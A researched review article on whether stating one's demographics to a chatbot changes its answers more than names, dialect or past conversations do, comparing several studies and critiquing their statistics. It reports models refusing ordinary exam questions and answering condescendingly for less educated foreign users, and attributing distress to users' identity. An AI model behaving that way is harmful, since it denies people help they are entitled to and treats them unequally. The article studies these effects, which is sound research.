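# Stating one's demographics to a chatbot: how much the answers change compared with saying nothing

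## What is compared: a stated identity, an indirect signal and no signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which compute each answer from all the text they receive. That text often includes information about the user. Some users state their age, gender or race, and others reveal it through a first name, a dialect or earlier conversations. To find out whether such information changes the answers, researchers add it to a prompt and compare the results. Most studies test only one kind of signal, often a plain statement such as "I am a woman" because it is easy to write and vary.

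Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, show with a single medical question why the choice of signal matters. A user has felt confused for an hour and asks whether, by professional medical standards, to go to the emergency room. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, answers "yes" when the prompt contains nothing about the user. The researchers then signalled the user's gender in several ways and got these answers:

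| How the prompt signals gender | Female | Non-binary | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is …", in the developer's instructions | no | yes | no |
| "I am …", in the user's own message | no | no | no |
| A first name, in either place | no | no | yes |
| An earlier conversation, real or machine-written | yes | yes | yes |

A researcher's conclusions about Gemma would depend on how the user's gender was signalled. A researcher who tested only "I am …" would find that Gemma treats the genders alike and advises all of them against going to hospital. Testing only names would suggest that Gemma sends men to the emergency room but not women, and testing only earlier conversations would show no effect. A doctor checked that the right answers to the medical questions do not depend on the user's demographics.

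### The signals and where they sit

Researchers use the word "cue" for anything in a prompt or its context that signals a user's demographic group. A stated cue names the attribute, as in "I am 60 years old" or "My gender is female". It can also ask the model to take the attribute into account. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) used such a cue, "keep in mind, I am Black", in requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. Even "I am Black" on its own may work as such a request, since people seldom mention a fact about themselves for no reason.

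An indirect cue suggests an attribute without naming it. First names have the longest history in research. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), traces the method to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

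Dialect is another indirect cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, translated questions into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". They also put conversation history, earlier turns between a user and a chatbot, before the test question. One history from a Black man opens with a question about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. The question doesn't mention race, and a human reader might well not guess the man's race from it.

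Artificial histories tend to be less subtle. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dialogues written by a language model, with one hint planted in every user turn, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. It compares these with matched dialogues that contain neutral filler and with others that state the group directly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, lists much smaller signals, such as emojis, lowercase typing, asking for the "cheapest" option instead of the "best", and spelling "colour" with a u.

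The same cue can appear in the system prompt, the user's message or stored memory. The system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A cue there refers to the user in the third person, while a cue in the user's message is usually in the first person and comes right before the question. ChatGPT can save a user's name in memory and carry it into later chats, and Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name, as Eloundou and colleagues describe. Tonneau and colleagues imitate stored memory with a line marked as memory, which reads "User name is Tyrone" for a name cue and "User is a Black male" for a stated one. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tests models on emotional understanding while the memory holds a whole profile of the user. Dialect can appear only in the question itself, because it is the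 question's wording.

In all these cases the identity belongs to the person asking. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards that person first-person fairness, and distinguish it from fairness towards people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. Other researchers instruct the model to play a member of a group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares names with stated labels as ways of setting up such a role. Playing a Hispanic woman is a different task from answering her questions, so results from one may not apply to the other.

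### Shift and group gap

A change in the answer can mean a shift or a group gap. The shift is the difference between the model's answer to a question with a demographic cue and its answer to the same question without one (the uncued baseline). The group gap is the difference between the model's answers for two groups when the same kind of cue signals each group.

Suppose researchers ask a chatbot the emergency-room question 100 times under each condition, and it answers "yes" 80 times when there is no cue.

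| Cue (invented data) | Women | Men | Shift, women | Shift, men | Group gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 50 | 50 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| First name | 65 | 95 | −15 | +15 | −30 |
| Conversation history | 78 | 82 | −2 | +2 | −4 |

The statement lowers the count by 30 for both groups, leaving no gap between them. The name moves each group's count by only 15, but in opposite directions, which opens a gap of 30. The statement therefore has the larger effect if we measure the shift from no signal, but the name does if we measure the gap between groups.

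The link between the two quantities is simple arithmetic. Write *b* for the baseline and *w* and *m* for the women's and men's counts. Then

*w* − *m* = (*w* − *b*) − (*m* − *b*),

so the group gap equals the difference between the two shifts, and the baseline cancels out. A study with no uncued condition can therefore measure a group gap perfectly well, but it cannot tell whether women lost or men gained. The formula also shows how far the two can come apart. Shifts of any size are compatible with a gap of zero, as long as they are equal. A large gap is compatible with an average shift of zero, as in the name row, but at least one of the groups must then have moved by half the gap or more.

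Both patterns occur in the Gemma example. Stating "I am …" changes the answer from yes to no for all three genders, so the answer shifts without creating a gap between them. Names change the answer for women but not for men, which creates a gap.

Averaging over many questions can hide a shift. If a cue changes ten answers from no to yes and ten others from yes to no, the mean stays the same even though twenty users got different advice. Tonneau and colleagues therefore compute the shift for each question before comparing cues.

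The history row in the invented table may show no effect. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers to the same prompt will differ, and that difference is the noise floor. If the true rate of "yes" is 80%, the difference between the "yes" counts in two batches of 100 has a standard deviation of nearly 6, which is more than the gap of 4 in the table. Researchers usually address this by repeating prompts. Weeber and colleagues draw three answers per prompt, and Tonneau and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts five times on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to see how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* avoids the randomness by making the model always output its most likely next word, but most people don't use a chatbot that way. The Gemma example illustrates the problem but is weak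 evidence about Gemma, because it gives only one yes or no per cell and some of those might well change on a second try.

### When a different answer is the right one

Whether an answer should change with the user's demographics depends on the question. Heart disease is far more common at 65 than at 25, so a chatbot is right to urge the older user with chest pain to go to hospital sooner. In a legal question used by Tonneau and colleagues, a user in Hanover, New Hampshire, works more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay and asks whether the employer is breaking the law. The answer should depend on the user's location, which determines which law applies, but not on the user's race. If a Black user is told "no" and a white user is told "yes", one of them has been misinformed.

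People usually call a wanted change personalization and an unwanted one bias. Tonneau and colleagues define the terms more technically, following the distinction between shift and gap. In their usage, personalization is a change in the answers within one group, and bias is a difference between groups on questions where the group should not matter. The two usages usually agree, but they differ on cases like Gemma's "I am …" row, where everyone gets the same changed answer. That counts as personalization in the technical sense, though it is hard to see who benefits from it.

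Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests don't allow for cases where a model should treat groups differently. Of the 37 language model test sets they reviewed, 32 are based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups the same. But the US military draft applies to men and not to women, and an answer that contradicts this is wrong. Their test set has 16,000 questions, half of which call for telling groups apart and half for treating them alike, so a model cannot do well by always ignoring identity or always using it.

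They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. The draft is a matter of law that anyone can look up, but value questions can't be checked that way. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) includes one question about whether there should be efforts to raise the share of Black or white Americans among sewing machine operators, and another about the same efforts among college teachers. The intended answer is equal treatment for the operators and a special effort for the teachers, where the paper assumes a history of under-representation. A reader who rejects affirmative action will mark the second answer wrong, and measuring shifts or gaps will not settle the disagreement.

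A patient's gender can be relevant to medical advice. Weeber and colleagues concede that extreme tiredness with nausea might not be an emergency for most men but is a heart attack symptom for many women. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three commercial models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's stated age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 6.7% of young women to the emergency room, compared with 96.7% of men of the same age. GPT-5.4-mini sent 6.7% of the women and 66.7% of the men, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 0% and 23.3%. The gap disappeared when the stated age was 65. The most likely diagnosis may differ between a young woman and a young man, which could justify some difference in the answers, but a difference this large in urgency for identical symptoms would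 need a strong medical argument.

It also matters whether the user wants their identity to shape the answer. Kantharuban and colleagues open with the example of a high school student asking which universities to consider. A student who writes that they are Black is recommended historically Black colleges, and may have wanted that. Another student only mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, but race still shapes the recommendations. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) call this second case implicit personalization, in which a model infers a user's background from indirect cues and tailors the answer to it. They draw on three schools of moral philosophy to judge, case by case, when this is acceptable.

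### Realism, and whether the cues measure one thing

Weeber and colleagues rate cues for external validity, the extent to which a test result holds in real use, by how often a model would come across them outside an experiment. They rate human conversation histories highest, because a history exists whenever a message is not the first in a chat. Names may be available from account data. They consider outright statements of identity less likely to occur naturally, which is plausible but needs checking against records of actual use.

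Realistic cues are harder to interpret than stated labels. A label such as "User is a Black male" changes almost nothing else in the prompt, so any difference in the answer probably comes from the label. Tonneau and colleagues point out that a name suggests social class as well as race, that a conversation history makes the prompt longer and adds other topics, and that using dialect changes the wording of the request. When one of these cues changes an answer, race is only one possible reason.

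A related worry is construct validity, meaning here whether different cues measure the same thing. A researcher who tests a list of names and then reports how a model treats Black users assumes that a stated identity or a dialect would have given the same result. If all three cues measured the model's treatment of Black users, they should change the same answers in the same direction. Both of the 2026 comparisons found that conclusions about a group can depend on the cue.

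The names in the Gemma example show that a cue can fail to identify the group it is meant to signal. For non-binary users, Weeber and colleagues chose names that men and women have about equally often. Many men and women have such names, and Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that many non-binary people don't. The "no" in that cell is therefore Gemma's answer to someone with an ambiguous name, who may not be non-binary.

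One check is the inference rate, which is how often a model, when asked, names the group that a cue was meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues measure it for race by showing a model the cued prompt and making it choose between Black, White and Unknown. A low rate suggests that the cue is a weak racial signal to that model. However, a guess made on request is not direct evidence of what the model relied on when it gave advice.

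Whether stating an identity changes answers more than hinting at it involves three questions. The first is whether stated cues produce larger differences, which needs separate answers for shifts and for group gaps. The second is what the stated cue is compared with, which could be a name, a dialect, a past conversation or a prompt with no cue. Even a prompt with no cue is not neutral, because Kantharuban and colleagues find that a model falls back on default assumptions about who is asking. The third is whether an effect that researchers produce by typing a label into a prompt also appears when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

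## Experiments that state the identity and use no other cue

The simplest way to test how a stated identity affects a model's answers is to ask the same question twice, once alone and once after a sentence or short paragraph about the user. This design works with any set of questions and doesn't require a list of names or speakers of a dialect. If the questions have known right answers, researchers can measure the change in correct answers gained or lost.

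Stating an identity can change the substance of a reply, such as by producing a wrong answer, a different recommendation or a refusal. It can also change the form, such as by adding a greeting in the user's language, a mention of the user's identity or a warmer tone. Three studies from 2026 measured both kinds of change, and each found much more change in form.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

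Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran an early large test of this design in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put short first-person biographies before 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered the questions with a biography and, as a control, without one. Ethan Perez and colleagues had compared "very educated" with "very uneducated" users in 2022, but they reported no baseline. The 2024 paper did not appear in conference proceedings until March 2026, long after newer models had replaced the three tested.

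The biographies varied the user's education, English and country of origin. In one comparison the researchers kept hobbies and other details the same and changed only the level of education, for a user from the United States and a user from Iran. The 2024 version of the paper gives these scores on the science questions, in percent correct:

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
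|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's score barely changed. Claude's fell 26 points with the less educated Iranian's biography and at most four with any other. Llama's fell between 12 and 23 points with every biography, and the drop for the educated American was almost as large as for the less educated Iranian. Nearly all of Llama's 23-point drop for the less educated Iranian comes from having any biography in the prompt, which a test of only that biography and the control would not have shown. On TruthfulQA, the same biographies raised Llama's score from 44.1% to between 45.7% and 50.1%, again with no obvious connection to education.

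Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated users from abroad, compared with 3.6% in the control condition and under 4% for every other type of user. GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse any type of user more often than the control. In one case Claude correctly told the control user that nuclear bombs release more of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but it refused to discuss explosives with a less educated Russian user and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Reading through the refusals, the researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones.

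Some of these replies may reflect role-play rather than contempt. Asked about the amniotic egg, Claude answered in the voice of a country man who had never heard of one and knew more about repairing cars. It seems to have played the man in the biography instead of answering him. The prompt was just the biography followed by the question, with nothing to explain the biography's purpose, so a model could take it as a part to play and answer as ignorantly as that character would. Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't separate such cases from the rest, and they acknowledge that their machine-written biographies are caricatures that may exaggerate the results.

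### A stated majority identity as a second control

The educated American in the table is a second control, showing how much of a shift comes from describing any user at all. In studies that add only one sentence, a stated majority identity can serve the same purpose.

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, took 50 questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups that people had sent to a counselling website. They left one version of each question unchanged, began a second with a statement such as "I identify as straight", and began a third with one such as "I am a lesbian", using several LGBTQIA+ identities across the set. In March 2026 they put every version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times, in separate chats, and coded the 450 replies by hand. They counted a behaviour as present for a version if it appeared in at least one of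 that version's three replies.

| Questions out of 50 with at least one reply that … | Original | Stated straight | Stated LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| is incomplete | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| treats the user in a discriminatory way | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| mentions the user's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| dwells on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Practical advice stayed broadly the same across the three versions. The clearest exception was the replies to a lesbian mother who asked how to help her severely depressed daughter. Unlike the replies to the original question, all three comforted her and offered practical strategies only if she asked again. The form of the replies, however, changed a great deal. For example, when a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, the reply discussed the social pressure that many gay men face, although he had not mentioned any.

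The results for the straight version all but rule out the possibility that ChatGPT acknowledges whatever people say about themselves. Stating an orientation at all accounts for only 1 of the 38 extra questions with a mention of identity, and the difference between groups accounts for the other 37. Counting a question if any one reply qualifies does inflate the figures. The 39 questions could mean anything from 39 to 117 of the 150 replies, but the range for the straight version is only 2 to 6.

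A difference in how often ChatGPT mentions identity is not necessarily a fault. Being a lesbian may affect loneliness in a way that being straight does not, and Callihoo and colleagues judged the focus on identity unnecessary for only nine questions. The single mention in the original version is odder, because a woman who had said nothing about her orientation asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop, and ChatGPT replied as though she had asked about being bisexual. The researchers don't explain this reply, but they used the app with its default settings, so something may have carried over from another chat.

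Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, used a larger set of controls. They collected 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. None of the posts mentioned the writer's identity. They tested each post unchanged and in 15 versions that began with a sentence of the form "I'm …". Nine versions named a marginalised group, such as Black, trans or immigrant, and four named a majority group (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). The other two said "student" or "teacher", to control for disclosing something personal that is not a demographic identity. Six models answered every version under two different system prompts, producing about 250,000 replies.

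Again, the substance of the replies changed little. With an ordinary system prompt, the models refused to engage, recognised suicide risk and pointed to crisis services at nearly the same rates for marginalised and majority groups, with almost all differences within two percentage points. The explanations of the distress changed more. In one set of posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash presented the writer's identity as a cause of the distress in 4.6% of replies to marginalised groups and 0.5% of replies to majority groups. In the other set, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5-9B's results were almost the same as Gemini's, while the other four models showed a much smaller difference or almost none. When the stated identity was "student" or "teacher", the rate never exceeded 1.4%. The rate for immigrants was by far the highest, reaching 34% for Gemini in the second set.

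One of these posts came from a person worried about rent, a relationship and a recent operation. After "I'm White", the model mentioned "financial worries". After "I'm an immigrant", the same sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead. This is hard to count as a change in form alone, because even if both replies recommend the same crisis line, the second drops a problem the writer described and adds one the writer never mentioned. Some identity-specific help is clearly a change in substance, and possibly a welcome one. Replies to LGBTQ+ writers included a dedicated service, such as a helpline for trans people, in 15% to 28% of cases, compared with fewer than 3% for immigrants.

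Goel and colleagues used another language model to detect these attributions, and one author checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 49. Their second system prompt, which they wrote with a clinician, cut attribution to under 1% overall. A developer's instructions can therefore largely suppress this effect of a stated identity, though in this case the models also responded less to identity in general.

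### Working code and safe advice

Programming gives a cleaner test of whether the substance of an answer changes, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the developer's gender. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave 1,055 Python problems to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They gave each model every problem once without a user description and once with each of 18 descriptions, which combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (junior and senior). Both models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could look for traces of the description in both the reasoning and the reply. They used a language model to count these traces after checking it against their own labels.

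| Share of texts containing … (%) | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, reply | GPT-OSS, reasoning | GPT-OSS, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste" | 19.2 | 65.4 | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less |
| text in the user's presumed native language | 9.9 | 32.5 | 1.4 | 25.3 |
| a reference to nationality | 30.2 | 8.6 | 70.1 | 16.7 |
| a reference to experience | 41.1 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 0.1 |
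| a reference to gender | 12.3 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 0.9 |

Both models mentioned nationality, experience and gender less often in their replies than in their reasoning. Someone who read only the replies would badly underestimate how often GPT-OSS considered the user's nationality. But mentioning an attribute in the reasoning doesn't mean that the attribute affected the program.

The effect on correctness was small for Gemini, which solved 67.6% of the problems without a description and 66.0% on average with one. The score was lower with all 18 descriptions, but the researchers ran each prompt only once and compared all 18 with the same baseline run. If that run's score was high by chance, every description would look harmful. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant difference was a fall to 64.0% with the description of a junior, non-binary Indian developer.

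GPT-OSS, by contrast, solved more problems with a description, an average of 41.2% compared with 36.7% without one, and all 18 differences were significant. Much of this gain is probably an artefact, because GPT-OSS often ran out of space while it was still reasoning. Even after retries, it had no usable answer to 275 problems without a description, compared with 177 to 228 with each description. These unfinished answers evidently counted as failures, since the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of all 1,055 problems. Among the finished answers, the success rate works out at about 50% without a description and 51% with one, although the two sets of problems are not quite the same.

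Gemini's programs also scored lower on an index of code maintainability. The score was 75.6 without a description, two to four points lower for senior developers and five to ten points lower for juniors. Gupta and colleagues call these effects negligible in their abstract, but medium or large for all nine junior descriptions in their results. They note that comments in Portuguese or Spanish might distort the index. Experience also differs from gender or nationality because a beginner may want a different program. GPT-OSS's maintainability scores showed no such effect.

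The substance of the answers changed more when the questions were about eating disorders. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B. Each question appeared alone and with 16 versions of a short profile written like a social media account. Every profile gave two attributes from race, gender and body mass index (BMI, or weight relative to height). Claude rated the replies for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour, and the researchers turned the ratings into a safety score from 0 to 100. A clinician rated a sample of the replies and gave the same label as Claude in 74% of cases.

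Adding a profile raised the safety score by six to eight points. But 70% of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder, and mentioning one raised the score by 10 to 14 points, so the increase doesn't show that models take more care once they know a user's race or gender. The study has no second control to separate the two effects. The researchers first generated each profile with details such as pets and favourite music, then inserted the identity attributes. They could have tested the profiles before adding those attributes, preferably without the eating disorder. The baseline also contains some cues, because some of the original posts mention the writer's weight or gender, which an added profile might contradict.

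The comparisons between profiles are more informative because only one attribute changes. Women received safer replies than men, and White users safer replies than Black or Asian users, with gaps generally below five points. Users with a low BMI received safer replies than those with a high BMI, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. Wang, Chu and colleagues connect this pattern with the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, White women. Some of the BMI gap is medically reasonable, since the low-BMI profiles described clearly underweight people who wanted to lose more weight. But users with a high BMI asked the same forum questions, and an eating disorder is dangerous for them too.

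Profiles lowered the score in only one category of harm, stereotyped views of who gets eating disorders. The scoring rules may partly explain this, because a reply can fail in this category by overlooking a user who doesn't fit the stereotype, and a question without a profile often doesn't describe such a user.

### Identity or wording

All five studies state the user's identity in the prompt, so they can't show whether a name or an earlier conversation would have changed the answers more. The effects they do find may also be partly due to how the identity is worded. For example, "I identify as straight" and "I am a lesbian" differ in the verb as well as in the group. The verb is unlikely to explain a difference between 2 and 39, but the wording varies much more in other studies. In the main experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the less educated Texan writes that his "talkin' ain't always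 proper", and the less educated Russian leaves out articles. A lower score for these users could be due to their lack of schooling or to their English. The biographies that differ only in education are better evidence, because the researchers kept the language similar. With these, Claude still scored more than 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one.

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a test that Gupta and colleagues ran before the main experiment in the code study. They described the same user to Gemini in five ways, varying only the wording and its position, and judged how strongly the description showed in the replies. A plain line of context had a weak effect, whether it came before or after the task. A structured list of attributes had a slightly stronger effect, and a first-person statement beginning "For context: I am" had a medium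 one. "You are assisting a developer with this background" had the strongest effect, and the researchers chose it so that there would be something to measure. The greetings in 65% of Gemini's replies therefore came in response to the strongest wording, and developers who mention their background in passing would probably see fewer.

Comparing against a majority identity cannot solve this problem, because studies normally state both identities in the same kind of sentence. The comparison can show that the group named in the sentence matters. Only studies that keep the identity fixed and vary the cue can show whether the group would matter as much if it were described in other words or not named at all.

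## Six ways of signalling the same person: the comparison by Weeber and colleagues

Weeber and colleagues kept the user's identity and the question fixed and varied only the cue. Their experiment, published in July 2026, used 1,666 questions, including the emergency-room question from the Gemma example. Gaps between groups were much larger when a statement signalled the identity than when a name or an earlier conversation did. Shifts from the answers given without a cue did not follow the same order, although Weeber and colleagues suggest otherwise in their conclusion.

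### Ten personas, six cues and ten million answers

The experiment uses ten personas, meaning users with one known attribute. They cover three genders (female, male and non-binary), four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and three age groups (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over). The six cues, the same as in the Gemma example, are a statement in the user's message or in the system prompt, a first name in either place, and a conversation written by a human or by a machine.

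Each cue comes in five variants. For the statements, these are different wordings, such as "I am …" and "My gender is …" in the user's message, or "The user is …" in the system prompt. The names come from voter registrations in North Carolina. For the female and male personas, the researchers kept only names tied to one combination of gender and ethnicity, with a threshold of 90%. They estimated the age a name suggests from the average age of voters with that name.

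The human conversations come from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 chats between 1,500 research participants and 21 language models. The participants gave their gender, ethnicity and age in a survey. They freely chose the topic of some chats, but had to discuss their values or something controversial in their community in others. The researchers placed a whole chat before the test question, regardless of its topic.

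A name or a chat can reveal several attributes at once, so to isolate race, for example, the researchers compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women aged 18 to 34, and did the same for four other combinations of gender and age. This wasn't always possible for non-binary users, because no PRISM participant who was Black or aged 55 or over identified as non-binary.

The questions come from four existing test sets:

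| Test set | Questions | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark | 500 | Answer medical, legal, government-benefit and political questions, or suggest a salary | Share of "yes" answers, or dollars |
| Am I the Asshole | 500 | Judge whether the writer of a Reddit post is in the wrong | Agreement with the verdict of Reddit users |
| Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset | 500 | Say whether a medical claim is true | Share of correct answers |
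| IssueBench | 166 | Write a text about a contested issue | How negative a stance the text takes, as rated by a language model |

The salary, medical, legal, benefit and political questions count as separate tasks in the analysis, bringing the total to eight. In every task except IssueBench, the model has to choose between two answers or give a number. This makes the results easy to count, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually let it explain its answer.

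Six of the seven models are open-weight: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The seventh is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. Each model answered every prompt three times, so the number of cued answers is

7 models × 1,666 questions × 10 personas × 6 cues × 5 variants × 3 answers = 10,495,800.

Another 34,986 answers, three per question and model, form the uncued baseline.

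### Why high correlations can hide large gaps

Weeber and colleagues first compare the results under different cues using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The correlation is between .91 and .96 for any two cues, and between .68 and .88 for any two models. By this measure, switching models changes the answers more than switching cues.

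The choice of cue may still matter, despite the high correlations between cues. Much of the agreement comes from the questions. The answer will be to go to hospital for almost anyone with crushing chest pain, and to stay at home for almost anyone with a mild cold, however the user's gender is signalled. Rank correlation also doesn't detect a change that affects all questions equally. If stating an age of 60 added $5,000 to every suggested salary, the salaries would stay in the same order and the correlation would still be 1.

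Something similar happens in the salary task. All the cues correlate above .98, and the paper concludes that they have little impact on salaries. But when users state their age in their message, the models suggest on average $7,849 more to users aged 55 and over than to those aged 18 to 34. The paper's text mentions salary gaps of up to $5,000, which is closer to the $5,286 its table gives for statements in the system prompt. With the other four cues, the gap between these two age groups is below $300.

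Weeber and colleagues also report that every correlation is significantly lower than 1. That would probably be true even if the cues were interchangeable, because answers vary even when the cue stays the same. A better benchmark would be the correlation between two batches of answers with the same cue.

### Group gaps under the six cues

To test for gaps between groups, the researchers used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between the groups' averages with the spread of answers within each group. It tests whether at least one group differs from the others. Where it found a difference, they compared the groups in pairs with the Tukey-Kramer test, which corrects for the number of pairs. The significance threshold was 1%. For each cue, the eight tasks and three attributes give 24 combinations, such as medical advice by age.

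Weeber and colleagues report how many combinations have a significant gap for three of the cues: 20 for statements in the user's message, 9 for human conversations and 1 for names in the system prompt. The numbers for the other three cues in the table below come from counting the combinations with a significant pair in the paper's appendix. Counting this way gives 19 rather than 20 for statements in the user's message, perhaps because ANOVA can detect a difference when no single pair is significant.

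The third column averages the size of all 72 pairwise gaps in the six tasks with percentage scores, ignoring their direction. Each of the last two columns shows one gap for all six cues, and an asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant gap, out of 24 | Average gap, in points | "Yes, seek care": 55+ minus 18–34, in points | Correct moral judgements: White minus Black, in points |
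|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, user's message | 20 | 2.4 | 13.1* | 4.0* |
| Statement, system prompt | 10 | 1.3 | 10.5* | 1.1* |
| Human conversation | 9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2* |
| Machine-written conversation | 4 | 0.4 | −1.6* | 0.1 |
| Name, user's message | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Name, system prompt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Statements in the user's message rank first on both general measures. Their average gap is almost four times that of human conversations. The gaps for names and machine-written conversations are so small that random sampling may account for much of them. The one significant result for names in the system prompt is weak evidence, since 24 tests at the 1% level have about a one in five chance of producing at least one false positive.

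The average is a useful check on the count of significant results because the tasks differ in size. Each persona's score rests on 52,500 answers per cue for moral judgement and 10,500 for medical advice, so a much smaller gap can be significant for moral judgement. This may partly explain why moral judgement has the largest number of significant results, 11 of a possible 18 across the six cues. Medical advice has 10, while political questions and IssueBench have 3 each. Weeber and colleagues note that personas made little difference in IssueBench, the only task with free-form writing, but its 166 prompts are too few to show that free-form answers are less affected in general.

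The choice of cue can matter a lot for medical advice. In one question, a user who has had blurred vision for a week asks whether to go to the emergency room. The right answers to these questions do not depend on the user's age. Yet when users state their age in their message, the models answer "yes" 13.1 percentage points more often for the oldest group than for the youngest. When the cue is instead a real conversation by someone of the same age, the gap is 0.3 points.

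The gap may be small with human conversations because the models can't infer from a chat whether the user is 25 or 60, or because they infer it fairly well but don't use it when they answer. We can't tell which from the answers alone. In either case, a test that states the user's age would greatly overestimate how much age affects these answers for someone who has chatted with the model before but not stated their age.

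### Statements do more than exaggerate

In some results, a statement produces a larger gap than an indirect cue, in the same direction, as it would if it were just a stronger version of that cue. In medical advice, the models more often tell Black users than White users to seek care. The gap is 8.9 points when users state their race in their message and 1.3 points when the cue comes from human conversations. In moral judgement, the models are less accurate for non-binary users than for men, by 7.1 points with statements and 1.7 points with human conversations.

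Other gaps change direction depending on the cue. Moral judgements are 4.0 points more accurate for White users than for Black users when users state their race in their message, but 1.2 points more accurate for Black users when the cue is human conversations. Both gaps are significant, so two researchers who each used only one of these cues could reach opposite conclusions about which group the models serve better.

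The appendix reports 16 significant gaps between pairs of groups when human conversations signal the user's demographics. Stating the demographics in the user's message produces a gap in the same direction in 11 of these cases and in the opposite direction in five. Four of the five reversals are in moral judgement. The other is in salaries, where people aged 55 and over are offered $2,155 more than those aged 35 to 54 when they state their age, but $666 less when human conversations signal it.

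In eight of the nine combinations where human conversations give a significant gap, statements in the user's message also give one, but never between exactly the same pairs of groups. In the ninth, legal advice by age, human conversations give a gap of 1.2 points between the two older groups, which a researcher who tested only these statements would have missed. Weeber and colleagues found a cue that matched human conversations exactly in only two of the nine combinations. The cue was a name in the system prompt in one and a statement in the system prompt in the other.

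### Five conversations per persona

The gaps with human conversations are less certain than their significance asterisks suggest. Each of the 52,500 moral judgements for Black users with this cue follows one of only five conversations. ANOVA treats the judgements as independent evidence about Black users, but asking the models more questions after the same five conversations does little to show how they would respond after a different one.

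As a rough illustration, suppose that accuracy varies between conversations with a standard deviation of one percentage point, even among users of the same race. The average for five conversations then has a standard error of 0.45 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.63, however many answers the models give. The gap of 1.2 points between White and Black users would be less than two standard errors and would not pass the 1% threshold. The true variation could be smaller or larger, but the content of the chats was not controlled, and chats about values and controversies might well influence a moral judgement.

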